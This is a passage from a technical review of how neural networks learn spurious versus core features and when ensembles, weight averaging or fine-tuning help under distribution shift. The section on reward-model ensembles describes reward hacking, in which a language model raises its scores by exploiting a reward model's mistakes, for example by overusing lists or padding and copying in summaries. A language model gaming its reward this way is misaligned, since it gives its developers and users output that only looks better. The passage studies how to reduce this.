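| Waterbirds | Original | 72.0 | 73.4 |
| CelebA | Original | 67.6 | 68.2 |
| MultiNLI | Original | 54.4 | 67.2 |
| CivilComments | Original | 43.7 | 69.6 |

The second row is the most relevant, because retraining the output layer tests the features themselves. The network trained with Adam had evidently learned more about vehicles. The differences on Waterbirds and CelebA are within the variation between runs. On the two text datasets, Adam also gave higher average accuracy, by 11 points on CivilComments, so gradient descent may simply have trained these models poorly.

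Like Qiu and colleagues, Vasudeva and colleagues used strings of +1s and −1s. The core feature depended on eight of the numbers, and the spurious feature was a single number that agreed with the label 90% of the time. They retrained the output layer to predict each feature and measured how well its predictions correlated with the feature's true value. The correlation for the core feature was 0.87 with Adam and 0.51 with gradient descent, while for the spurious feature it was 0.36 with Adam and 0.78 with gradient descent. When they initialised the weights differently, the correlations for the core feature were closer, at 0.84 with Adam and 0.75 with gradient descent.

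In this experiment, the network trained with Adam learned the spurious feature early and then mostly lost it. Losing it is good if the feature is never useful again. Vasudeva and colleagues call the features learned with Adam richer, but a rich representation in Zhang and Bottou's sense would keep both features, because a later task might depend on the one that was spurious in the first.

### Why a shortcut comes first

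The theorem of Pezeshki and colleagues about gradient starvation applies to networks whose features are fixed before training. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove a similar result for a two-layer network that has to learn its features. Its inputs are strings of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as XOR. Neither number predicts the label alone. The third number is a shortcut that agrees with the label except in a small share $\lambda$ of examples. Training uses stochastic gradient descent, which is gradient descent on small random batches, and proceeds as follows:

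1. The shortcut correlates with the label from the start, so the network's weights on it grow exponentially. The weights for the XOR rule grow too, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$.
2. The network soon classifies the examples that fit the shortcut correctly, with growing margins.
3. These examples stop contributing to the gradient. They are nearly all the data, so learning of the XOR rule almost stops.

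If exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough (the theorem requires $\lambda$ to be much smaller than $1/\log d$), the network ends up right on almost every example that fits the shortcut and wrong on almost every exception. This still holds after about as many steps as the network would need to learn the XOR rule without the shortcut. No weight decay is involved. The core feature never develops, rather than developing and then disappearing, and the same seems to have happened with the vehicles when the digit matched the label in every picture.

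With more exceptions, the outcome changes. Each exception that the network confidently gets wrong pulls against the shortcut, and the shortcut stops growing when the margin reaches

$$\gamma^*=\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

If 5% of the examples are exceptions, as in Waterbirds, $\gamma^*$ is about 2.9. The gradient then doesn't vanish, and the network can still learn the XOR rule, but later. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simplified model of a single neuron, the weights for the rule grow at a rate of $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^*$, which is about 0.40 when 10% of the examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are. In simulations of the whole network, some neurons eventually learned the rule while others kept the shortcut. This agrees with the separate neurons that Qiu and colleagues observed, and with the view of Kirichenko and colleagues that a network often has both features. But this case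 is supported only by simulations and the one-neuron calculation, not by a proof for the whole network.

### Large steps, sparse networks and robustness

Andriushchenko and colleagues found that large learning rates make a network's activity sparser. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that large rates also make networks rely less on spurious features, which is evidence against sparse networks being generally fragile. They trained networks on datasets such as coloured digits, in which between 2.5% and 10% of the examples were exceptions to the spurious correlation. Networks trained with higher learning rates were more accurate on test data without the correlation, and kept more of their accuracy when the researchers removed many of their neurons. The pattern also held for a pretrained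 vision transformer on CelebA. In a comparison using ResNet-18, large learning rates combined robustness and compressibility at least as well as changing the batch size or adding a penalty on the weights, and using a large rate with such a penalty sometimes did better still.

Barsbey and colleagues propose that large steps make the network's output scores grow quickly, before it has learned the core feature. Suppose the network relies on the shortcut and has a margin of $m$ on the examples that fit it and $-m$ on the exceptions. Each exception contributes $e^m$ times as much to the gradient as each of the other examples. If 5% of examples are exceptions, they together outweigh the rest once $m$ exceeds 2.9, the same threshold as LaBonte and Muthukumar's. Small steps would approach this threshold gradually, but large ones can overshoot it, and the exceptions then push the network strongly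 away from the shortcut. In the experiments, networks in which exceptions at some point made up a larger share of the loss ended up more robust. This is a correlation, but it fits the proposed mechanism well.

This mechanism works only if some training examples break the usual pattern. If every bird in the training data stood in front of its usual background, relying on the background would never cause confident mistakes, and larger steps would not lead the network to learn the bird's shape. Zhang and Bottou's argument about completely redundant features therefore still applies when learning rates are large.

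The effect of learning rate also complicates the comparison between optimisers. On MNIST-CIFAR, Vasudeva and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 for gradient descent, which Barsbey and colleagues used as their low rate in a comparison with 0.1. Some of Adam's advantage on MNIST-CIFAR may therefore come from a poor choice of learning rate for gradient descent. The experiment with strings of +1s and −1s is better evidence, because Vasudeva and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each optimiser.

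Language models are another example of a simpler network that isn't worse. Attention, which relates the words of a text to each other, multiplies two weight matrices together. Weight decay on both matrices acts like a penalty on the strengths of the independent directions in their product, and tends to remove the weakest ones. In Han and colleagues' OLMo-2 models, a weight decay of 1.0 roughly halved the number of directions needed to account for most of that product. Among the models trained on 20 tokens per weight, those with this decay did best after fine-tuning.

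Whether such simplification is harmful depends on the kind of shift. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks with more class separation transferred worse when the classes changed. Barsbey and colleagues used the same measure of separation but kept the classes the same and broke a spurious correlation. In their networks, more separation went together with more robustness.

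## How different the members of an ensemble must be

The training data, the optimiser and the learning rate all affect which features a network learns, so networks that differ in these should complement each other better than networks that differ only in their random seed. But training each member separately takes a lot of compute, so developers would like the members to share most of their training. How much they can share depends on what the ensemble is for. Small differences between members may be enough to average out random mistakes, but members can make up for each other's missing features only if they have learned different ones.

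### Networks trained by different methods

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, collected 82 image classifiers and paired a standard ResNet-50 with others. Some differed from it only in their random initial weights, while others differed in settings such as the learning rate, in architecture, in training objective or in training data. Most comparisons used networks with 74% to 78% accuracy on ImageNet, so that none was much more accurate than the ResNet-50.

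The main measure, error inconsistency, is the share of test pictures that exactly one of the two networks in a pair gets right. It was lowest for pairs with different initial weights and highest for pairs with different training data.

Let $\bar a$ be the pair's average accuracy, $d$ its error inconsistency, and $c$ the share of these disputed pictures that the ensemble gets right. Both networks are right on a share $\bar a-d/2$ of all pictures, so the ensemble's accuracy is about

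$$\bar a-\tfrac{d}{2}+cd=\bar a+\left(c-\tfrac12\right)d.$$

The members' differences help only if the ensemble does better than a coin toss on the disputed pictures. For that, the network that is right usually has to be the more confident one, so that it dominates the average. This ignores pictures that both networks get wrong but their average gets right.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that $c$ rose with $d$. Two ResNet-50s with different seeds were about equally confident on the pictures that only one of them got right. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions, was much more confident than ResNet-50 on the pictures that only CLIP got right, and less confident on those that only ResNet-50 got right. CLIP did better on pictures of man-made things, and ResNet-50 did better on pictures of nature.

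The largest gain came from pairing ResNet-50, at 76.5%, with ALIGN, another caption-trained network, which reached 75.5% without training on ImageNet's labels. Their ensemble reached 83.4%, so $(c-\tfrac12)d$ was about 7.4 points. This would happen if, for example, a quarter of the pictures were disputed and the ensemble got 80% of those right.

Much of this gain probably came from extra data, which changing the seed can't supply. ALIGN learned from a far larger collection than ImageNet. Adding it raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B3, which had trained only on ImageNet, from 80.9% to 84.9%, but raised that of BiT, which had already trained on a much larger collection, only from 82.9% to 83.2%.

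Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also tested the features directly by training a linear classifier for ImageNet on a random subset of ResNet-50's features combined with a random subset of its partner's. The combined set was no larger than ResNet-50's own. The classifier did better than one trained on all of either network's features, and the gain was larger when the networks' training methods differed more. So the number of features can't explain the benefit, which supports Zhang and Bottou's view that single networks miss useful ones.

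These tests mostly used ordinary ImageNet pictures. Members that make less similar errors don't necessarily give an ensemble an extra advantage under distribution shift, since Abe and colleagues' mixed-architecture ensembles had no effective robustness.

### Reward models with separate or shared pretraining

A reward model scores a language model's answers. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers for which people have marked the better one, then use it to choose among new answers or to train the language model. Either use creates a distribution shift, because high-scoring answers increasingly differ from those people compared. The language model can also get high scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking.

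In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether ensembles prevent this. They pretrained T5, a text model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes. For each task, they fine-tuned every pretrained model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They could then compare ensembles of five models that shared their pretraining with ensembles of five that didn't.

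On ordinary test data, the 25 models had similar accuracy. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They disagreed much more when choosing the best of 16 new summaries. Two models with the same pretraining chose the same summary 57% of the time, and two with different pretraining did so 40% of the time.

When a reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, the average score rose by 2.21 as measured by that model, by 1.96 as measured by models with the same pretraining, and by 1.68 as measured by models with different pretraining. Relative to the 1.68 figure, the model that made the choice overestimated the improvement by 0.53, and models with the same pretraining shared about half of that overestimate.

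The table shows how often the chosen answer beat an ordinary answer from the same language model, as judged by a larger reward model. The ensembles average their members' scores.

| Task | Weights per reward model | One model (%) | Five, same pretraining (%) | Five, different pretraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| Summaries | 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
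| Summaries | 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Helpful answers | 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Helpful answers | 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Helpful answers | 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

Separate pretraining was better in every row. The judge had been trained on the same preference data as the models it judged, so it may make some of the same errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that hadn't been trained on these data, as a judge. PaLM 2's judgements also favoured ensembles over single models, but on helpful answers they showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble.

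The pretraining seed also determined which text each model saw, because pretraining ended before a full pass through the collection. Some of the advantage may therefore come from pretraining on different text.

A single larger model often did as well as an ensemble of smaller ones. Five separately pretrained models with 770 million weights each (3.9 billion in total) scored 85.0% on summaries, compared with 85.3% for one model with 3 billion weights. On helpful answers, the ensemble scored 79.2% and the single model 77.9%. Five of the smallest models did worse on both tasks than one model with 770 million weights, despite having more weights in total.

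Separate pretraining helped more when Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to train the language model, which moves its answers further from the original data. A penalty $\lambda$ limits how far the language model may move. With the smallest reward models and $\lambda=0.05$, the judge's average score for helpful answers was 1.03 for a single reward model, 1.50 for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 1.75 for one with separate pretraining. Halving the penalty lowered the scores to −0.35, 0.04 and 1.22. Separate pretraining prevented most of the drop, but the smaller penalty still made the answers worse.

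Every member of the ensemble shared some errors. After training for helpfulness, about half the answers contained lists, versus about 8% of the answers in the human preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages, while training for factual accuracy made news summaries shorter and less likely to include numbers. All the reward models gave higher scores to outputs with these changes, so averaging the scores couldn't prevent the changes.

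### Separating late in training

Developers can avoid the cost of several full pretraining runs by training one model part of the way and then continuing it several times, with the remaining data in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much spread this loses. They used language models that read single bytes, with up to 170 million weights, and compared each pair that shared its early training with a fully independent pair. If $f$ is the shared fraction of training, then

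$$\text{share of spread lost}\approx 0.857\,f^{0.445}.$$

The exponent is close to one half, so the loss grows roughly as the square root of $f$. The table compares this formula, fitted on recent web text, with results on held-out text from the training collection. It also gives the saving in training compute for a pair, which is $f/2$.

| Training shared | Spread lost, formula | Spread lost, five model sizes | Compute saved |
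|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% | 5–10% | 0.3% |
| 2.5% | 17% | 12–17% | 1.3% |
| 12.5% | 34% | 30–34% | 6% |
| 62.5% | 70% | 62–75% | 31% |

If ensemble members share the first eighth of training, their spread falls by about a third, and this saves only 6% of the compute. Sharing the first half would reduce the spread by about 63% and save 25% of the compute. In a model with 2.8 million weights, averaging two independent runs lowered the loss by 0.030 bits per byte, while averaging two runs that separated after 62.5% of training lowered it by 0.007.

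Early training thus strongly influences how a model will differ from others, as Yunis's results on shared early training also suggest. The exact numbers are less certain, because there was only one parent model and one independent pair at each size. The formula also can't hold for $f=1$, where it gives an 86% loss of spread, although identical models have no spread.

### Small adapters on one pretrained model

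Of the common ways to make several fine-tuned models, the one that takes the least compute is to freeze a pretrained model and train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each member. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained pairs of adapters on models that had completed 62.5% of their training. The spread was two to four times smaller than when they continued training all the weights from the same point. Starting from a shared point had already removed about 70% of the spread between independent models, so the adapters kept only about a tenth of it. Larger adapters improved the individual models, but even the largest kept less than half the spread of training all the weights.

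Adapters trained for a new task might differ more from one another than these, which were trained only by continuing pretraining. Pham, Truong and colleagues (2025) tested such adapters in *Promoting Ensemble Diversity with Interactive Bayesian Distributional Robustness for Fine-tuning Foundation Models*. They fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, on six sets of common-sense questions. An ordinary ensemble of adapters did no better than a single adapter, averaging 77.3% compared with 77.7%.

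Their own method adds a reward for disagreement about the wrong answers. It takes each member's probabilities for the wrong classes and scales them into a vector of length one. For two members with vectors $u$ and $v$, the reward is proportional to

$$1-(u\cdot v)^2,$$

which is 0 if they divide their mistakes among the classes in the same way and 1 if they have no mistaken class in common. This method averaged 79.7% on the common-sense questions. But it also steers training towards flat regions of the loss, so the gain might not come from diversity.

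Pham and colleagues varied the strength of the diversity reward on image tasks with 1,000 training examples each. Accuracy on a set of textures rose from 67.2% without the reward to 71.7% with it. But a different flatness setting raised accuracy without the reward to 69.2%, so the gain was about 2.5 points when both versions were well tuned. A very strong reward lowered accuracy.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded any difference between predictions, including differences in the probability of the right answer, and found almost no net gain. Rewarding only differences in the probabilities of wrong answers may avoid some of this harm, though the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

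### Random noise around one model

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, built ensembles without any gradient training after pretraining. Their method works as follows:

1. Make a large number of copies of a language model, such as 5,000, and add small random noise to every weight.
2. Test each copy on a small set of examples of the task.
3. Keep the best copies, usually 50.
4. Let each of these answer a new question, and take the most common answer.

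On models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, this mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning with the same training compute. But it used 50 answers per question, while the other methods used only one in the main comparison. Those methods also improved when Gan and Isola combined several of their answers by voting.

Gan and Isola conclude that large pretrained models are surrounded by a "thicket" of experts in different tasks. For a model with weights $\theta$ and score $s(\theta)$, they define the density of good solutions as the probability that random noise $\epsilon$ improves the score by at least $m$:

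$$\delta(m)=\Pr\big[s(\theta+\epsilon)\ge s(\theta)+m\big].$$

The density rose with model size. The copies of larger models also differed more in what they were good at, since the noise that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others. If these results are right, models with nearly identical weights can have usefully different abilities.

Part of the improvement was superficial. An ensemble from a model with 3 billion weights scored 86.7% on school mathematics problems. Of that score, 19.0 points came from problems that the original model had answered correctly but in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from problems that it had got wrong.

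A single selected copy also did much worse than 50 copies voting, which suggests that selection alone isn't very reliable. If all 5,000 copies had a true accuracy of 65% and made their mistakes independently, the best copy would still score about 77% on 200 test examples by luck.

### The same gains from a frozen model

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (October 2026), Dufour, Gardès and colleagues reproduced the gains and then asked whether the noise had to be in the weights. Adding noise to all the weights of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a public language model, raised accuracy on a number puzzle from 66.6% to 90.8%. Noise in just one component of the model's first block achieved at least 85% of that gain.

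They then left the model unchanged and added noise only to its output. Each member has one random number for every token in the vocabulary, and adds it to that token's score at every step of every answer. If $p(v)$ is the original probability of token $v$, member $i$ uses

$$p_i(v)\propto p(v)\,e^{\sigma\epsilon_{i,v}},$$

where $\epsilon_{i,v}$ is the random number and $\sigma$ sets its strength. One member might slightly prefer "therefore" and another "so". For the same text, every member computes exactly the same features.

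The table shows the results on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Both methods with selection chose 50 members out of 1,000.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model, one answer | 63.3 |
| Noise in all weights, selection and voting | 74.7 |
| Ordinary random sampling and voting, no selection | 77.7 |
| Noise in the output, selection and voting | 81.3 |

With 5,000 copies to choose from, noise in the weights reached 80.7%. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 300 problems, which would give each a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the table doesn't establish that output noise is the better method. The two methods didn't differ significantly in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, with 5,000 candidates each. Averaging the weights of noisy copies into one model gave only 62.0% on MATH-500, so the gain doesn't come from finding better weights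 somewhere between those of the copies.

Voting can produce large gains without new features. Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time and otherwise gives one of six wrong answers, each 10% of the time. A single answer is usually wrong, but among 50 answers the right one will almost certainly be the most common. If one wrong answer came up 50% of the time instead, voting would usually choose it.

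The members of such an ensemble can be very similar because a small change early in a long answer affects everything after it. If noise changes the preferred token at only 1% of steps, a 500-token answer has a 99% chance of changing somewhere. Members with similar next-token predictions can therefore give very different answers.

Selection matters more when a model is weak. On the number puzzle, a model with 1.5 billion weights reached at most 34.3% accuracy with sampling and voting, and 37.4% with noise in the weights and selection. But selection can favor copies that use a shortcut. On a chemistry task, noise in the weights raised the same model's accuracy to 24.9%, mostly because the selected copies named the most common reaction type for 76% of examples. Naming that type for every example would have scored 31.9%.

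According to Dufour and colleagues, the methods are similar because small changes to the weights mainly shift the output scores. A linear approximation of these shifts correctly predicted 89.7% of the changes in the preferred token. Dufour and colleagues don't rule out a thicket of experts, and they tested language models only up to 7 billion weights, while Gan and Isola found the highest densities of experts in larger models. But the gains from voting aren't evidence for such experts, because a frozen model produces them too.

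### Noise under distribution shift

Dufour and colleagues also tested image classifiers under distribution shift, using DINOv3, a pretrained network with 6.7 billion weights. For each copy with noise in its weights, they fitted a new linear classifier. For output noise, they fitted one classifier to the unchanged network and added random numbers to its class scores. In both cases they selected ten members using labelled validation data. They also tried a single correction, calculated without any random search. For each class $c$ it adds

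$$b_c=\log\pi_{\text{true}}(c)-\log\pi_{\text{pred}}(c),$$

where $\pi_{\text{true}}$ is the class's real frequency in the validation data and $\pi_{\text{pred}}$ is how often the classifier predicts it. If 20% of the pictures show waterbirds but the classifier finds them in only 10%, the correction adds $\log 2$ to the waterbird score.

The table gives the change in percentage points. FMoW contains satellite images from different regions of the world.

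| Dataset and measure | Original accuracy (%) | Noise in weights | Noise in output | Calculated correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, average over classes | 88.4 | 0.0 | −0.2 | – |
| FMoW, worst region | 35.1 | +1.0 | +6.2 | +3.7 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 78.9 | +0.3 | +5.0 | +5.0 |

Adding noise to the weights was the only change that could alter the features, and it barely helped, even when each copy got a new classifier. The larger gains came from changing how readily the classifier chose each class. On Waterbirds, a single shift of the decision threshold worked as well as the ensemble. An ensemble's success under distribution shift is therefore weak evidence of new features unless the single network it is compared with gets the same labelled data and the same chance to adjust its output.

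Zhang and Bottou's new-task experiments meet this condition, because they also fitted a new classifier to the single network. Better calibration therefore can't explain why separately trained networks did better on iNaturalist.

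## Whether one fine-tuned network can replace an ensemble

Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights tend to have similar features, so one well-tuned or merged network might replace several. The evidence mostly supports this. Averaging the weights of such networks works about as well under distribution shift as running them all as an ensemble, and fine-tuning one network with heavy random masking can work even better. Combining what separately trained networks have learned into one network is harder. Ordinary fine-tuning is often a poor basis for these methods because it can raise accuracy on data like the fine-tuning examples while lowering it on other data.

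### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, tested pretrained image networks on ten distribution shifts after either fine-tuning every layer or freezing the features and training only a new output layer. To reduce this distortion, they also tried training the output layer first and then fine-tuning every layer. The table gives percent accuracy. For DomainNet, they trained the networks on sketches and tested them on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same objects.

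| Method | In-distribution, average | Shifted, average | DomainNet, shifted | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning every layer | 85.1 | 59.3 | 55.5 | 92.3 |
| New output layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 | 79.7 | 82.7 |
| Output layer first, then every layer | 85.7 | 68.9 | 80.7 | 93.5 |

Full fine-tuning did worse than training only a new output layer on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which closely resemble the original data.

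Kumar and colleagues attribute the problem to feature distortion, which a very small network can illustrate. Let its output be $v(b_1x_1+b_2x_2)$, where the sum in brackets is its only feature and $v$ is the output weight. The right answer is $x_1+x_2$, and pretraining has already found the ideal feature, with $b_1=b_2=1$. In all the fine-tuning examples, $x_2=0$. Fine-tuning in very small steps then goes as follows:

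1. The new output weight starts at $v=0$, so the network's answers are too small.
2. The gradient increases both $v$ and $b_1$, since either change helps.
3. The weight $b_2$ stays at 1, because $x_2$ is always zero and $b_2$ gets no gradient.
4. Training stops at $v\approx0.79$ and $b_1\approx1.27$. Their product is 1, so the network is right on every fine-tuning example.

On new data where $x_2$ varies, the network multiplies $x_2$ by 0.79 instead of 1. Training $v$ alone would have given $v=1$ and the right answer everywhere. Fine-tuning after that would change nothing, so the two-step remedy works here.

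For two-layer linear networks with good pretrained features, Kumar and colleagues prove that the error on shifted data stays above a bound throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early can't solve the problem. In their experiments, even when they used the shifted test data to decide when to stop, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy on that data, compared with 67.1% for training only a new output layer.

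The direct evidence of distortion is weaker. On a set of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The theory correctly predicts that the features of shifted images move less, but they moved almost as far.

The remedy also doesn't always work. In *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP on one DomainNet style at a time and tested it on the others. The two-step method averaged 60.0% accuracy, compared with 61.5% for ordinary fine-tuning and 70.1% for CLIP without fine-tuning, which classifies a picture by comparing it with captions that name the classes. An output layer fitted to one style reached only 62.4%, so the first step may have replaced a good output layer with a worse one.

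### Fine-tuning that improved both

Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, report no such trade-off. They fine-tuned ten networks that their company or other groups had pretrained on microscope images of tissue. The features of such networks often reflect a laboratory's scanner and stain as well as the tissue. A robustness index measures how far images with similar features share a tissue type and not just a hospital. Fine-tuning raised this index for all ten networks, from an average of 0.72 to 0.87. It also raised every network's average score on 63 medical tasks, from 54.9 to 56.6 overall.

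Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned networks to predict labels on one distribution, using a loss that doesn't penalise changes that hurt performance on other distributions. Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned without labels and tried to make the features independent of scanner and stain, which directly targets the cause of the shift. They also fitted a new classifier for each medical task, so their results don't depend on whether an old output layer still suits the changed features. In the main text, they describe their fine-tuning method only as lightweight and label-free, so it is hard to tell what produced the gains.

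The fine-tuning may have made existing features more prominent without adding many new ones. On a collection of 16 tissue datasets, linear probes of the ten networks averaged 83.2 before fine-tuning and 83.3 after. In one network, the features of images from five hospitals clustered by hospital before fine-tuning and by the presence of a tumour afterwards, although none of these hospitals had supplied images for the fine-tuning. However, Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that the robustness index, which describes the features, doesn't directly measure accuracy on a task at a new hospital.

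### When averaging weights resembles averaging predictions

When the shift isn't known in advance, developers can instead fine-tune several networks and merge them. Let $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$ be the weights of $M$ networks, $\bar\theta$ their average, and $\delta_i=\theta_i-\bar\theta$ each network's distance from it. If the distances are small, the raw score of network $i$ is approximately

$$f(x,\theta_i)\approx f(x,\bar\theta)+\nabla f(x,\bar\theta)\cdot\delta_i+\tfrac12\,\delta_i^\top H\,\delta_i,$$

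where $\nabla f$ contains the first derivatives with respect to the weights and $H$ the second derivatives. The $\delta_i$ add up to zero, so the middle term disappears when we average over the networks:

$$\frac1M\sum_i f(x,\theta_i)\approx f(x,\bar\theta)+\frac1{2M}\sum_i\delta_i^\top H\,\delta_i.$$

To first order, averaging the weights gives the same scores as averaging the networks' scores. The remaining difference grows with the square of the distance between the networks' weights.

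One simple network has two weights, $u$ and $v$, and multiplies its input by $uv$. With weights $(1.1,\,0.9)$ or $(0.9,\,1.1)$, it multiplies by 0.99. With their average, $(1,1)$, it multiplies by 1, a difference of 0.01. The weights $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ are ten times as far apart. Both multiply the input by 0, but their average still multiplies it by 1, so the difference is a hundred times as large. The weights $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ compute the same function, but their average, $(0,0)$, always outputs zero. Averaging networks trained from different initial weights can fail in a similar way.

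*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) introduced a method called DiWA, which averages the weights of independently fine-tuned networks. It splits the expected error of the average under distribution shift into

$$\text{bias}^2+\frac1M\,\text{variance}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{covariance}+O(\Delta^2).$$

The bias is the error that remains when predictions are averaged over all possible runs. The variance measures how much predictions differ between runs, the covariance how much two members err together, and $\Delta$ how far the members are from their average. With a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, using five networks reduces the sum of the variance and covariance terms from 1 to 0.6, and no number of networks can bring it below 0.5. Members that differ more have a lower covariance, but if they are too far apart, $\Delta$ cancels the benefit. DiWA set a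 record on DomainBed, a standard collection of distribution-shift tests.

### WiSE-FT and model soups

The simplest useful average combines a fine-tuned network with the pretrained network it came from. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, call this WiSE-FT. If $\theta_0$ are the pretrained weights and $\theta_1$ the fine-tuned ones, it uses

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1,$$

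and $\alpha=0.5$ is usually close to the best choice. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, list the following accuracies for a medium-sized CLIP network. The five shifted datasets include sketches, artistic renditions and photographs that an earlier network misclassified.

| Network | ImageNet (%) | Average of five shifted datasets (%) |
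|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 68.3 | 58.1 |
| Fine-tuned on ImageNet | 81.3 | 53.8 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 63.0 |

WiSE-FT was about as accurate as the fine-tuned network on ImageNet but 9.2 points more accurate on the shifted data. That looks like the effective robustness that Abe and colleagues failed to find in ensembles, but the two networks WiSE-FT combined differed in much more than their seed. One had learned only from captioned web pictures and was already unusually robust. WiSE-FT preserves that robustness, so its success is weak evidence that combining networks trained on the same data would help.

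A model soup averages the weights of several fine-tuned networks. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP network 72 times on ImageNet with random settings, such as learning rate and training length. To build a "greedy soup", they started with the most accurate network and tried adding the others in descending order of accuracy, keeping each one only if the averaged network did no worse on held-out ImageNet data.

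| Method | ImageNet (%) | Average of five shifted datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single network | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Average of all weights | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |

On the shifted data, the greedy soup did as well as the ensemble but required running only one network. Part of the soup's advantage over the best single network is that it avoids the risk of choosing the wrong network. The second-best network was only 0.5 points behind the best on ImageNet but 4.0 points behind on the shifted data, so ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to accuracy on the shifted data. With a much larger pretrained network, the soup's lead over the best single network shrank to 0.3 points on the shifted data.

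Soups did worse than ensembles at high learning rates, as one would expect if large steps had moved the networks further apart. Both methods worked better at moderate learning rates.

A similar method works for language models. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averages the weights of an early and a late snapshot from fine-tuning on reasoning problems. The early snapshot produces more varied answers, while the late one is more often right on the first attempt. The averaged model combines these strengths, and reinforcement learning reaches higher accuracy with less data when it starts from this model than from either snapshot.

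### Spreading reliance over many spurious features

Lin and colleagues argue that averaging can help even if it adds no core features. In their example, two networks learn to tell dogs, cows and camels apart. Both use the animal's shape, but one also relies on the background and the other on the fur. Both are then tested on a dog with brown fur, like a camel's, standing on grass, where the training data always showed cows.

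| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that uses background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Network that uses fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both networks are wrong, but the average of their scores is right because they make different mistakes. This can happen only when there are at least three classes. With two, both networks would favour the same wrong class, and so would their average. Lin and colleagues found that WiSE-FT was right on a substantial number of shifted images that both the pretrained and the fine-tuned network got wrong.

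They formalise the argument with networks that each use two core features and three spurious ones. Each feature adds one point to a class's score. Suppose that in the new data each spurious feature points to the right class with probability 0.4 and to each of two wrong classes with probability 0.3. Ignoring ties, a single network is wrong only when all three of its spurious features point to the same wrong class, which has a probability of $2\times0.3^3$, or 5.4%. If two networks use entirely different features, their ensemble has four core features and six spurious ones. A wrong class then wins only if at least five spurious features point to it and none point to the right class, which has a probability of $14\times0.3^6$, or about 1.0%. The proportion of spurious features is the same, but the ensemble is wrong less often because more of them have to point to the same wrong class.

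This explanation requires the spurious features to fail independently. Lin and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits surrounded by 32 coloured patches, each of which predicted the digit perfectly during training. They trained two networks that differed only in their initial weights. On moderately shifted data, the networks scored 71.1% and 71.8%, and their ensemble scored 78.6%. On the most strongly shifted data, the networks scored 26.0% and 26.6%, and the ensemble scored 29.3%, a gain of only about 3 points. With a single coloured patch, both networks learned the same spurious feature and the ensemble hardly helped.

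Lin and colleagues also suggest why averaging weights sometimes works better than averaging predictions. In their simplified model, the weight-averaged network multiplies two sets of summed weights, so a feature that both networks use counts four times as much as one that only a single network uses. With averaged predictions, it counts twice as much. The extra emphasis on shared features helps if they are mostly core ones, but does harm if both networks rely on the same spurious feature.

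One member can also dominate the average by being too confident. On the photographs chosen because an earlier network misclassified them, the fine-tuned CLIP network was right 37% of the time but gave its answers an average probability of more than 70%. Lin and colleagues reduced this overconfidence by fine-tuning with softened labels and blended images, which raised WiSE-FT's average accuracy on the five shifted datasets from 63.0% to 64.9%. Shrinking the weights of the ordinary fine-tuned network before averaging worked almost as well, so most of the gain probably came from better-balanced confidence.

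### Masking nine-tenths of the representation

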